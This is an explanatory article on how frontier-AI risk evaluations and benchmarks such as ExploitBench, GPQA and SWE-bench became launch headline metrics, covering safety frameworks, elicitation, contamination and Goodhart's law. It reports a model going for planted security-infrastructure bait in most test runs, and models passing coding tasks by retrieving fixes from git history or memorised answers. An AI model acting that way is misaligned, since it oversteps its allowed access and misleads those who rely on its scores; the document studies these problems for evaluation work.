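# Risk-Assessment Benchmarks as Headline Metrics in Frontier AI Launches

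## Risk evaluations, product benchmarks and how they differ

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, test each new model to find out whether it could cause severe harm and to show customers how good it is. Several of the safety tests now appear in launch announcements as proof of quality. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Days earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had cited the same score as part of the evidence that the model was dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

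A risk evaluation is a test meant to show whether a model has a capability that could cause severe harm. Some researchers call it a dangerous-capability evaluation. A product benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that buyers and developers use to compare how well models do useful work. Either can supply a headline metric, a score that a developer features in its launch post to show how good the model is. The launch post is the public announcement of a new model, written for customers and the press. Most safety results go in the system card, a longer document that the developer publishes alongside the model.

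### What each sort of test is for

A risk evaluation is meant to show the most a model could do for someone determined to misuse it. The tester therefore switches off the safeguards, supplies good tools, allows many attempts and compares the result with a level of danger chosen in advance. A product benchmark is meant to show buyers how well the model usually works in the form on sale and how it compares with rival models. A product benchmark score that is too high mostly disappoints customers, but a risk evaluation score that is too low can hide a danger.

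Astra's ExploitBench score fits the first description. OpenAI obtained it from a version without production safeguards, and the launched version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, so most customers could not use the ability it measured at launch. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, also examined Astra and stated its finding in terms of risk. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concludes that offensive use of the model "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", though the attacks Irregular observed did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

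In practice, the distinction between risk evaluations and product benchmarks is less clear. OpenAI's launch tables give each model's highest score at any effort setting, for both office work and hacking. Developers have good commercial reasons to show a product at its best, and some of the methods they use to do so are also ones a risk evaluator needs.

### How a safety framework turns results into decisions

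A safety framework is a developer's written policy linking levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Its purpose is to settle in advance what the developer will do about a worrying evaluation result, so that the result leads to action. A capability threshold is the level at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research group, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

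In that first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) borrowed from biosafety levels, the graded rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It put its models at the time at AI Safety Level 2. A model would reach Level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it scored 50% overall on tasks chosen to reveal early signs that it could replicate itself without human help.

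Anthropic committed to testing for Level 3 after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better training methods) and also every three months. It designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold margin of effective compute below the capability it was concerned about, so that a model would not reach that capability between rounds of testing. If a test triggered and the Level 3 security measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. Otherwise, it would pause and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, Anthropic could write new tests and amend the policy. If the model really was close to Level 3, training had to wait until the security measures were ready.

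OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed in December 2023. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each area would get one rating before safety measures and another after them. OpenAI could release a model only if all its ratings after safety measures were medium or lower, and could develop it further only if they were all high or lower.

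Both policies have changed substantially. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps capability thresholds but replaces fixed levels with published Risk Reports and reasoned arguments for safety. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a High model before release and for a Critical model during development too. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI said it was still working towards structured safety arguments. In 2023, one way a model could reach Critical in cybersecurity was by being able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "across all software projects". By 2026 OpenAI had lowered this threshold to many hardened, critical real-world systems, and Astra was the first model it judged to have met it. OpenAI based that judgment on public and private benchmarks and on attacks that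 experts had the model attempt. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

### How a score can mislead

A risk evaluation depends heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do on a test. For example, a model trained to be harmless may refuse a dangerous task it could perform, and a tester who counts the refusal as inability will understate the danger. Anthropic guarded against this in 2023 by counting a model as Level 3 if further work costing less than 1% of its training budget could bring it to that level. OpenAI planned to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned (trained further) for the misuse in question.

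Elicitation includes choosing a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step. This choice can greatly affect scores. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) notes that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of software-repair tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. Such a score describes the model and scaffold together, and a developer who tests with a poor scaffold learns little about what an attacker could do with a better one.

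Scores can also overstate a model's ability when test questions or answers appear in its training data, a problem called contamination. SWE-bench tasks come from public code on GitHub, and OpenAI warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen them already. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates models. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, is close to this point, since the six models from three companies in OpenAI's launch table for Astra all score between 92.6% and 96.0%.

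Hill-climbing means repeatedly changing a model or its setup to raise the score on a chosen test. For example, a team might try forty prompts on a coding benchmark and keep the one that scores best. Much ordinary engineering works this way, and it does little harm as long as the team can check the result on another test that it has not used for tuning. OpenAI evidently expects readers to suspect hill-climbing, since it wrote in a footnote to Astra's results on one coding test that the prompt "was not optimized for the eval".

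### Goodhart's law and its four variants

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) opens with the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

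Neither wording explains how the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the paper's model, a decision-maker cares about a goal *G* but can observe only a metric *M*, so they accept whatever scores above a cut-off on *M*. For a benchmark, *G* is the ability people care about and *M* is the test score.

In the regressional variant, if *M* equals *G* plus random noise, selecting the highest *M* selects for luck as well as real ability. Suppose twenty versions of a model each have an 80% chance of answering any given question correctly. On a test of 100 questions, chance will typically move each version's score by about 4 points, and the best of the twenty will score around 87%. A developer that announces the 87% is reporting a real score, but the chosen version is no better than the other nineteen. Manheim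 and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that it is also the easiest variant to overcome, because anyone who knows the size of the noise can discount for it.

That remedy works well only when very large errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law* shows that with normally distributed errors, a higher score is still weak evidence of a better result. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in the goal, a higher *M* goes with a lower *G* among the top scores. A leaked answer key produces errors rather like these, since it can lift a mediocre model's score above those of all the models that haven't seen the answers.

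In extremal Goodhart, the metric tracks the goal within the range where people studied it but not beyond. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is stronger than the instrument can handle. A coding benchmark can fail in a similar way near its maximum score, where a growing share of the unsolved tasks are broken. One task in the original SWE-bench required a model to reproduce a warning message word for word, although the task description never mentioned the message. Passing that task is better evidence that a model has seen the answer than that it can program well.

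Causal Goodhart arises when the decision-maker's intervention breaks the link between a measure and what it is meant to track. A teacher who drills pupils in exam technique raises their marks, but the marks then reveal less about what the pupils know. Training a model on thousands of exercises in a particular benchmark's format has a similar effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) contains another case, which applies to any benchmark with an automatic grader. Informative answers tend to be good and long, so a grader may learn to favour length. Developers who then select for high grades get longer answers that are no better.

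The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. A benchmark's designer wants to measure something, but a model's developer wants a high score on launch day and can train on near-copies of the questions or report only the scaffold that did best. The model may also be an adversary. The 2022 work on reward models left this possibility out because the models it covered were too weak to manipulate their own scoring. By 2026 that was no longer a safe assumption. OpenAI built a test from very hard exploit-writing tasks and left the surrounding security infrastructure as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, went for the bait in 56% of runs when OpenAI tested it without production safeguards, while Astra never did.

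### Three origins that people run together

GPQA, SWE-bench Verified, Humanity's Last Exam, METR's time horizon and the offensive-cyber suites were built for quite different purposes, although all have some connection to safety work and are easily grouped together as safety benchmarks. A developer that trains towards one of these tests makes it less useful for its particular purpose, so the damage differs from test to test.

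Some tests exist to trigger safeguards. Offensive-cyber suites serve this purpose even when developers did not write them, because developers run public suites as well as their own when they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. If training inflates or distorts those scores, they become a less reliable sign that safeguards are needed. SWE-bench Verified fits this group less well. Academic researchers built the original SWE-bench to measure software repair, and OpenAI worked with them on a cleaned-up version in August 2024 because it was using the test to track the medium level of model autonomy. OpenAI's 2023 rules allowed it to release models rated medium or lower, and SWE-bench was one of several tests for the medium rating, so no score on it could have stopped a launch.

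GPQA came out of safety research, but no safeguard ever depended on its scores. David Rein and colleagues wrote it in 2023 for experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise an AI system whose answers they cannot easily check. A model that has learned the questions spoils the experiment, but it does not cause anyone to miss a safety warning.

Humanity's Last Exam and the time horizon are general capability tests from safety organisations. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, made the exam with the data company Scale AI as a broad test of expert knowledge. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do on their own, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that METR predicts the model will complete at a given rate, usually 50%. The time horizon is the hardest of the five to classify because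 METR's interest in long tasks grew out of concern about models acting autonomously, and under its earlier name, ARC Evals, it advised Anthropic on the autonomy tests in the 2023 policy. But the time horizon measures general ability, and no particular task length marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

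## GPQA, from oversight experiment to science score, 2023 to 2026

GPQA was the first of the five tests to become a headline metric in model launches. Rein and colleagues released it in November 2023, and by March 2024 Anthropic was quoting GPQA scores to show that a new model was better than GPT-4.

GPQA was written for research on scalable oversight, which addresses a problem in training. Developers improve their models partly by having people rate answers, and this works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. A rater who is not a chemist can't check a proposed synthesis and may reward an answer because it sounds right, so the model may learn to give answers that only sound right. No AI surpassed experts in every field in 2023, but researchers could imitate that situation on a small scale with a design called sandwiching. Non-experts work with a model whose ability lies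 between theirs and that of experts, and the researchers check whether a procedure, such as a debate between two copies of the model, brings the non-experts closer to the experts' accuracy.

Scalable oversight experiments require questions whose answers the researchers know but a non-expert can neither work out nor look up. *Safetywashing* (2024), an analysis of AI safety benchmarks, quotes Rein and colleagues' hope that GPQA's difficulty "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments".

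### How Rein and colleagues built the test

Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry, who had PhDs or were studying for them, wrote four-option questions in their own fields and explained the right answers. A second specialist in the same field tried each question and commented on it, and the writer could then revise it. Another specialist tried the revised version, and then three people with comparable training in a different field attempted it with unrestricted web access. These non-experts could earn large bonuses for correct answers and spent more than half an hour per question on average. The process cost about $120,000.

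*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that the specialists agreed with the question writers 65% of the time, while the non-experts chose the right answer 34% of the time. GPT-4 scored 39%, and guessing would have given 25%. The test's full name is Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A because the non-experts did so poorly.

The experts' 65% depends on the quality of the questions as well as the experts' skill, because an expert could disagree with a question's writer either by making a mistake or because the question was bad. Rein and colleagues read the experts' comments and found that the expert admitted a mistake in about a quarter of the disagreements. Counting these cases as agreement raised the figure to 74%, so up to 26% of the questions collected might have had no single clear answer.

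GPQA filtered its questions into a main set of 448 and a Diamond subset of 198. A question qualified for Diamond only if both specialists answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. It also had to be one that no more than one of the three non-experts answered correctly.

### Why the test suited a leaderboard

Oversight researchers need an answer key to tell whether a non-expert has been misled. With the same key, anyone can grade a model automatically in minutes, without hiring an expert. GPQA's questions were also hard enough to leave models plenty of room to improve. On MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8% and GPT-4 86.4%, which gave Anthropic little to advertise, but on GPQA the gap was almost 15 points.

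Resistance to web search also helped in both settings. It stopped participants in an experiment from looking up the answer and gave buyers some assurance that a model had done more than repeat a web page. GPQA scores also tracked the growth of models well. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that most models trained with less than 10^24 arithmetic operations did little better than chance on Diamond. Above that level, accuracy rose by around 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training computation.

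Developers settled on Diamond because its answers were the most trustworthy. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, which Anthropic published with those models, explains that the company focused on Diamond because experts agreed on the solutions and people outside the field still failed. Epoch AI called Diamond a "higher-quality" subset when choosing it as one of the first two tests for its public results hub. Diamond's smaller size makes its scores less precise. For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error is about 3.6 points on Diamond's 198 questions, compared with 2.4 on the main set's 448.

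### From Claude 3 to saturation

Anthropic announced Claude 3 on March 4, 2024. The announcement, which AIwire (2024) reprinted, listed GPQA among "common evaluation benchmarks" as a test of "graduate level expert reasoning", although the benchmark was less than four months old. Claude 3 Opus, the largest model, scored 50.4% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 35.7% for GPT-4, both without worked examples in the prompt. In the accompanying document, Anthropic put GPQA under core capabilities, separate from its assessments of catastrophic risk.

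Anthropic also disclosed that results varied so much from run to run that it averaged ten runs, shuffling the answer options each time. Opus scored 53.3% with five worked examples in the prompt, and 59.5% when Anthropic also had it answer each question 32 times and took the most common answer. These changes in testing method added nine points without changing the model, but Anthropic used the lowest of the three figures in its comparison with GPT-4.

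OpenAI gave GPQA a much bigger role six months later. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's launch post for o1 on September 12, said in its opening paragraph that the model "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on the test. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering. The model scored 77.3% on Diamond, compared with 50.6% for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-4o. Customers got only an early version that day, o1-preview, which scored 73.3%.

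In 2025 the leading models scored in the mid-80s. xAI reported 87.5% for Grok 4, Google 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI 85.7% for GPT-5. Epoch AI reran the test on these and five other models and found no significant difference from the developers' figures, so there is little sign that developers were reporting majority-vote scores as single-answer scores. Epoch's standard errors of 2 to 3 points were too large to detect small exaggerations, and six of the eight developers reported a higher score than Epoch obtained, usually by less than 2 points.

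A rerun by Epoch on the same questions also cannot reveal contamination, because a model that has memorised an answer will give it no matter who runs the test. GPQA's questions are public, and some have been copied outside the original files, where a canary string in those files does not cover them. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA*, the documentation for a government-built version of the test, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from a testing company, both print the same physics question in full.

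By spring 2026 the test no longer distinguished between the leading models. *GPQA Diamond*, a list of developers' reported scores on the site There's AI For That, has Gemini 3.1 Pro at 94.3% in February, GPT-5.4 Pro at 94.4% in March and Claude Opus 4.7 at 94.2% in April. The gap between the highest and lowest of these scores amounts to less than half of one question. The Next Web (2026) called the differences "within noise", and in May Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) used GPQA as its main example of a kind of test that had become obsolete.

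By September Vals AI had stopped running Diamond on new models, but other testers continued. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page of independent results, gives Astra 96.3%. LLM Reference's *GPQA*, a benchmark tracker, lists an October run by Epoch in which Gemini 4 scored 96.4%.

Scores this high are hard to interpret because some of the questions are probably still wrong, since two specialists can agree with a writer for bad reasons. LabIndex, a benchmark catalogue, cites an estimate by Epoch that about 8% of Diamond questions may be invalid. If that is right, a model that knew all the science and guessed on the invalid questions would score about 94%. A model that scores 96% may be matching the answer key on some faulty questions, either by working out the writer's likely mistake, which takes some skill, or by having seen the answers.

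### What the "PhD-level" claim rests on

The PhD comparison needs a human score on the same questions, and several are in circulation. The best known is 65%, from Rein and colleagues. Artificial Analysis gives this as the expert score on Diamond, but it comes from the whole collection before filtering, including the bad questions. The original specialists scored 81.3% on Diamond itself, according to LabIndex, but this overstates their ability because questions were selected for the subset based on their correct answers, including lucky ones.

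OpenAI produced the fairest of the baselines by recruiting new experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a *Nature* story that Human Progress excerpted. The o1 model answered about 15 more of the 198 questions correctly. But OpenAI did not disclose in the launch post how many experts it had recruited, how long they had or what incentive they had to answer correctly. Rein and colleagues had paid bonuses for correct answers, and an expert on a flat fee might give up sooner on a question that takes an hour.

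The lead also came mostly from physics, where OpenAI reported that o1 scored 92.8% on single attempts, compared with 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. The post gave no expert scores by subject, so readers can't tell from it whether o1 outperformed the experts in chemistry.

That doubt matters less now, because a score of 96% is more than 50 questions ahead of OpenAI's experts and well above even the flattering 81.3%. On short, closed questions in these three sciences, the leading models of 2026 are clearly better than the specialists who took the test.

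GPQA questions may not measure what people mean by a PhD. Doctoral students spend years choosing a problem and finding out why their methods fail, whereas a GPQA question comes with the problem set and the right answer among four options. OpenAI cautioned that o1's GPQA result did not make it more capable than a PhD "in all respects". The essay *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* treats higher scores as evidence of better information retrieval. That seems too strong to me, given how much scores depend on letting a model think.

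In Vals AI's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.4% without extended thinking and 75.3% with it, and Grok 4 Fast scored 62.1% without it and 85.4% with it. Thinking time adds no new facts to a model, so recall alone can hardly explain gains of 8 and 23 points.

### Use in oversight experiments

Researchers did use GPQA for oversight experiments, its original purpose, but with language models in place of people. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, drew two of their nine tasks from it. They cut each question to two options, the right answer and one wrong one, and asked a judge model to choose. In the debate condition, two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In the consultancy condition, one copy argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask that copy questions.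 The judges also answered alone, as a baseline.

In one GPQA task, the debaters could quote from the question writer's explanation, which the judge could not see. In the other, nobody had extra material, so the debaters' only advantage was being more capable than most of the judges. The second task is closer to the problem of supervising an AI more capable than its supervisors.

Kenton and colleagues ran their significance tests on groups of tasks, so the results for the second version pool GPQA with four other question sets. Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy, but only GPT-3.5 did significantly better with debate than when answering alone. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. In the tasks with hidden material, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B.

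When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, judges were just as convinced by its wrong choices as by its correct ones. This was the most worrying result, because training on the judges' verdicts could reinforce the model's mistakes. Judges caught far more of these errors when a second model argued the other side.

Kenton and colleagues used model judges because models are cheaper and faster than people, and they name the lack of human judges as a limitation. The experiment therefore did not use GPQA's most expensive feature, the measured failure of skilled people to answer its questions with half an hour and a search engine. It also tested debate only for questioning finished models, and did not train any model on the judges' decisions.

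Repeating the work with people and a current model would be harder than it was in 2024. If non-experts accepted every answer from a model that scores 96%, they would outperform every expert baseline without any oversight procedure. Researchers can still instruct a model to defend wrong answers. But if they want to test whether people can catch a model's own mistakes, they now have only seven or eight Diamond questions per model to use, and the answer key may be wrong on some of those.

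## SWE-bench Verified, from risk tracking to coding headline, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI prepared SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to help judge the risk of its models. Developers then made it the standard score for advertising a new model's programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI advised them to stop using it.

### How a task works

SWE-bench takes its tasks from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. Issues are bug reports or requests that users post on GitHub, where many projects keep their code. A programmer who resolves an issue submits a pull request, which contains the changed code and usually some tests to show that the change works. As OpenAI describes the setup, the model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue.

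To succeed, a model must pass every test in two hidden groups. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass after the human programmer's fix, known as the gold patch. Tests in the second group pass both before and after that fix, so a failure there means that the model has broken something that used to work. A model's code can look quite different from the gold patch and still pass.

In one fair task, a user of the mathematics library SymPy reported that the function kernS crashed on (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test runs the function on that expression and checks the answer, so any real fix would pass. Other tasks are less fair, because the project's maintainers wrote the tests to check one particular fix and had no reason to allow for others.

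### Why OpenAI cleaned up the tasks

OpenAI had found that some SWE-bench tasks were close to impossible, so scores underestimated the models' ability. A model could therefore have reached the medium level of autonomy without its score showing it.

OpenAI therefore hired 93 developers who knew Python to review 1,699 tasks chosen at random from the original set. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to fail a valid solution. OpenAI removed a task if any reviewer rated it 2 or 3 on either measure or reported another serious fault. Reviewers marked 38.3% of the tasks as too vague and 61.1% as having unfair tests. The review removed 68.3% of the tasks overall, leaving about 540, of which OpenAI kept 500.

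GPT-4o had solved 16% of the original tasks with the best open-source scaffold, and it solved 33.2% of the cleaned set. Some of that gain could have come from dropping hard tasks, so OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a developer would need to complete them and compared scores within each group. Success rates within a group would have stayed the same if the review had only left a larger share of easy tasks. They rose, most clearly in the two easiest groups, which supports OpenAI's view that the original set had understated what models could do.

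Most tasks in the cleaned set are small. The reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take a developer less than 15 minutes, and only 45 would take more than an hour. Even a perfect score would therefore be weak evidence that a model could work alone for a day. OpenAI noted at the time that the benchmark covered only a narrow part of the medium level.

### From 22% to 95%

Anthropic has the longest continuous series of scores. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* collects nine of them, starting with 22.0% for Claude 3 Opus in October 2024. Successive scores differed by 9 to 16 points at first and by 0.52 to 3.7 points later. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record of 80.9% at its release on November 24, 2025, according to Neural Intelligence's *Claude Opus 4.5*. The next model in the series did not score higher.

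Scores then jumped in April 2026, when Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported 93.9%, 13 points above Claude Opus 4.6. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports 87.6% for Opus 4.7. Two months later, Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | Date | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | October 2024 | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 80.9% |
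| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 80.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 93.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 87.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by June 2026 | 88.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 95% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 95.5% |

Differences of a point or two in such a table mean little. Keenable lists Opus 4.6 at 81.42%, while Anthropic's later system cards list it at 80.8%. That gap of about 0.6 points is larger than the smallest step in Keenable's series.

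Testers also differ in which tasks they run. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* documents an independent run of the benchmark that left out 16 of the 500 tasks. A model that solved all the others and none of those 16 would gain 3.2 points from the omission. The actual effect is probably much smaller, since at least one earlier run had solved 11 of them.

The scaffold matters more. In February 2026 Epoch upgraded its scaffold and test environments and let models produce more text, and scores improved so much that its main chart no longer shows the older results. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, cites a 5.2-point spread for one model across three coding agents. It also counted 99 self-reported scores out of 100 on a popular leaderboard that June, so readers were mostly comparing scores from setups that each developer had chosen.

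Repeated attempts can make an even larger difference. Anthropic's 2026 system cards report the average of five trials, which estimates how often a single attempt succeeds. In earlier launches, Anthropic also reported high-compute results from many parallel attempts, and Keenable leaves these out of its series. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task on each try, its average over five trials will be around 50%, but at least one of the five will succeed 97% of the time. A developer with a good method for picking the best attempt can report a score close to 97%.

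### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on February 23, examined whether the models or the remaining tasks had caused the slowdown.

OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138 tasks. This rate does not estimate how common such flaws are across the whole benchmark, because the sample included only tasks that o3 did not solve consistently.

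The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was what OpenAI called a narrow test, one that required a detail of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need. One task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that it reads type hints when drawing diagrams. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, but that name is not in the issue. A model that solves the problem with a function of another name fails before any test runs.

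Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for features that the description leaves out. In a SymPy task, the original programmer had fixed three bugs in one function with a single pull request. The task describes only the third bug, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed. The remaining 5.1% had other faults. Three reviewers had screened each task in 2024, and any one of them could reject it, but these faulty tasks still passed.

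OpenAI also found contamination. It had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks its staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the website-building toolkit Django, the tests require a new parameter named edit_only that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 added the parameter after mentioning in its written reasoning that one existed, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", which it could have learned from Django's published release notes.

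The task is set before anyone had written the parameter, so a programmer at that point could only have guessed its name, though a Django expert today might know it too. The example also shows that contamination can happen without anyone copying the benchmark into the training data, because ordinary documentation written after the fix contains details that some of the tests require.

To find out how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the identifier, description, gold patch and tests. It then had 15 turns to draw details from the other model, and could change its approach after every answer. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each answer contained. If the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer in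 its questions. OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples they later published.

All three models reproduced material from at least some tasks. Given a fragment of one task's description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that the Django developers had added to their login code. Gemini was given only a task's identifier and reproduced details of the description and the corrected line of code.

The published example for Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker. Opus quoted a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, but the gold patch deletes those lines. They were in the old version of the project, which any model attempting the task can read, and GPT-5 had already said in its question what the change was meant to stop. The example shows that Opus had memorised some of Astropy, but it is poor evidence that Opus had memorised the fix.

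OpenAI also did not publish the number of tasks on which each model showed strong contamination. The probe therefore showed that leaks existed at three developers but did not measure how much they had raised anyone's score. OpenAI had some commercial reason to reject a benchmark on which a rival held the record. But it implicated its own model first, and the faulty tests are public, so anyone can check the get_annotation example.

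### Scores above the honest ceiling

The audit allows a rough estimate of the highest score a model could reach without having seen the answers. The 82 flawed tasks, 59.4% of the 138 audited, make up 16.4% of the full 500. If no model can pass those 82 without having seen the answers, and the other 418 are sound, the highest possible score is 83.6%.

The true ceiling could be higher, because OpenAI described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and some of them must be only difficult. A programmer might happen to choose the name get_annotation, or fix all three SymPy bugs out of thoroughness. The ceiling could also be lower, because the engineers did not examine the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. If o3 solved some of those from memory, the audit would have missed their flaws.

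The record in February 2026 was 80.9%, less than three points below the estimate, which may be why progress had slowed. Every Claude model in the table from April onwards scores above the estimate. Mythos 5's score of 95.5% means it solved about 478 tasks, so even if it solved all 418 sound tasks, it must also have passed about 60 of the 82 flawed ones. The minimum is about 52 for Mythos Preview and 25 for Opus 4.8.

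The jump surprised people who had followed the benchmark closely. A commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had worked out how to convert Verified scores into task lengths but never published the method, because the test seemed certain to saturate well below 100% and nobody knew at what score. The commenter had not been sure that 93.9% was possible.

To screen for memorised answers, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability that the solver had reproduced the gold patch from memory. The screening model looked for signs such as identical code where other approaches would have worked, or the same distinctive comments, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler check searched for copied comments. Anthropic removed a task from the comparison if any attempt by any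 model looked suspicious, then recalculated the scores with stricter and looser definitions of suspicious.

Mythos Preview kept a large lead over Opus 4.6 throughout. At a setting that removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench variants, the lead shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement, and noted that the model had also improved on internal tests that appear in no training data.

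The screen is good evidence that Mythos Preview is a much better programmer than Opus 4.6. It is weaker evidence about how the model got past 84%. A model that remembers only that Django has a parameter called edit_only can write the rest of the solution unaided, and the result may not look much like the gold patch. Anthropic also reported some signs of memorisation in all three variants. In one case the model worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the official one at the end. When Anthropic put suspicious tasks back in, the older models' scores fell and Mythos Preview's held steady. Anthropic acknowledged that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks.

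Skill probably accounts for part of the excess. Stronger models study a project's conventions more carefully, so they guess names better. They also tend to do more than the description asks, which helps when the tests check for behavior it doesn't mention. But these skills are hard to separate from memory when every project in the benchmark is famous and every fix is years old. Above about 84%, a higher score shows that a model is better at producing what the hidden tests check for, which it could have learned in several ways.

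### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended replacing Verified with SWE-bench Pro, a test from the data company Scale AI. Pro's public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, and they require larger changes across more files than in Verified. Scale AI also drew on private code. When OpenAI checked Pro for leaks in the same way, it found fewer and milder ones, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch from memory. The Center for AI Safety also switched its public dashboard to Pro because leading models were nearing the maximum score on Verified, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

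The essay *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* raised the first objection a day after OpenAI's recommendation. It describes an audit of 100 random Pro tasks, done largely with Claude. The audit found many tests that barely checked the feature they were meant to test. In one task, users of a web forum should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. In another, the original programmers made "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of" and wrote tests to match. They later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark kept the early tests, so a correct solution fails.

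Developers adopted Pro anyway. Opus 4.6 had scored 53.4%, and in April Mythos Preview scored 77.8%. In June, Pro was one of the main coding results in Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* gives Fable 5 a score of 80.3%, but Anthropic's system card gives that score to Mythos 5 and reports 80% for Fable 5, which ran with its production safeguards on. The best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

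Models solved some Pro tasks by looking up the answer. A project's folder often contains its git history, a record of every change to the code, which can include the fix if the test was prepared carelessly. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built an agent to review models' attempts at Pro tasks. According to Hyrax (2026), Cursor found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the history or the web in 63% of its successes. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score dropped from 87.1% to 73.0%.

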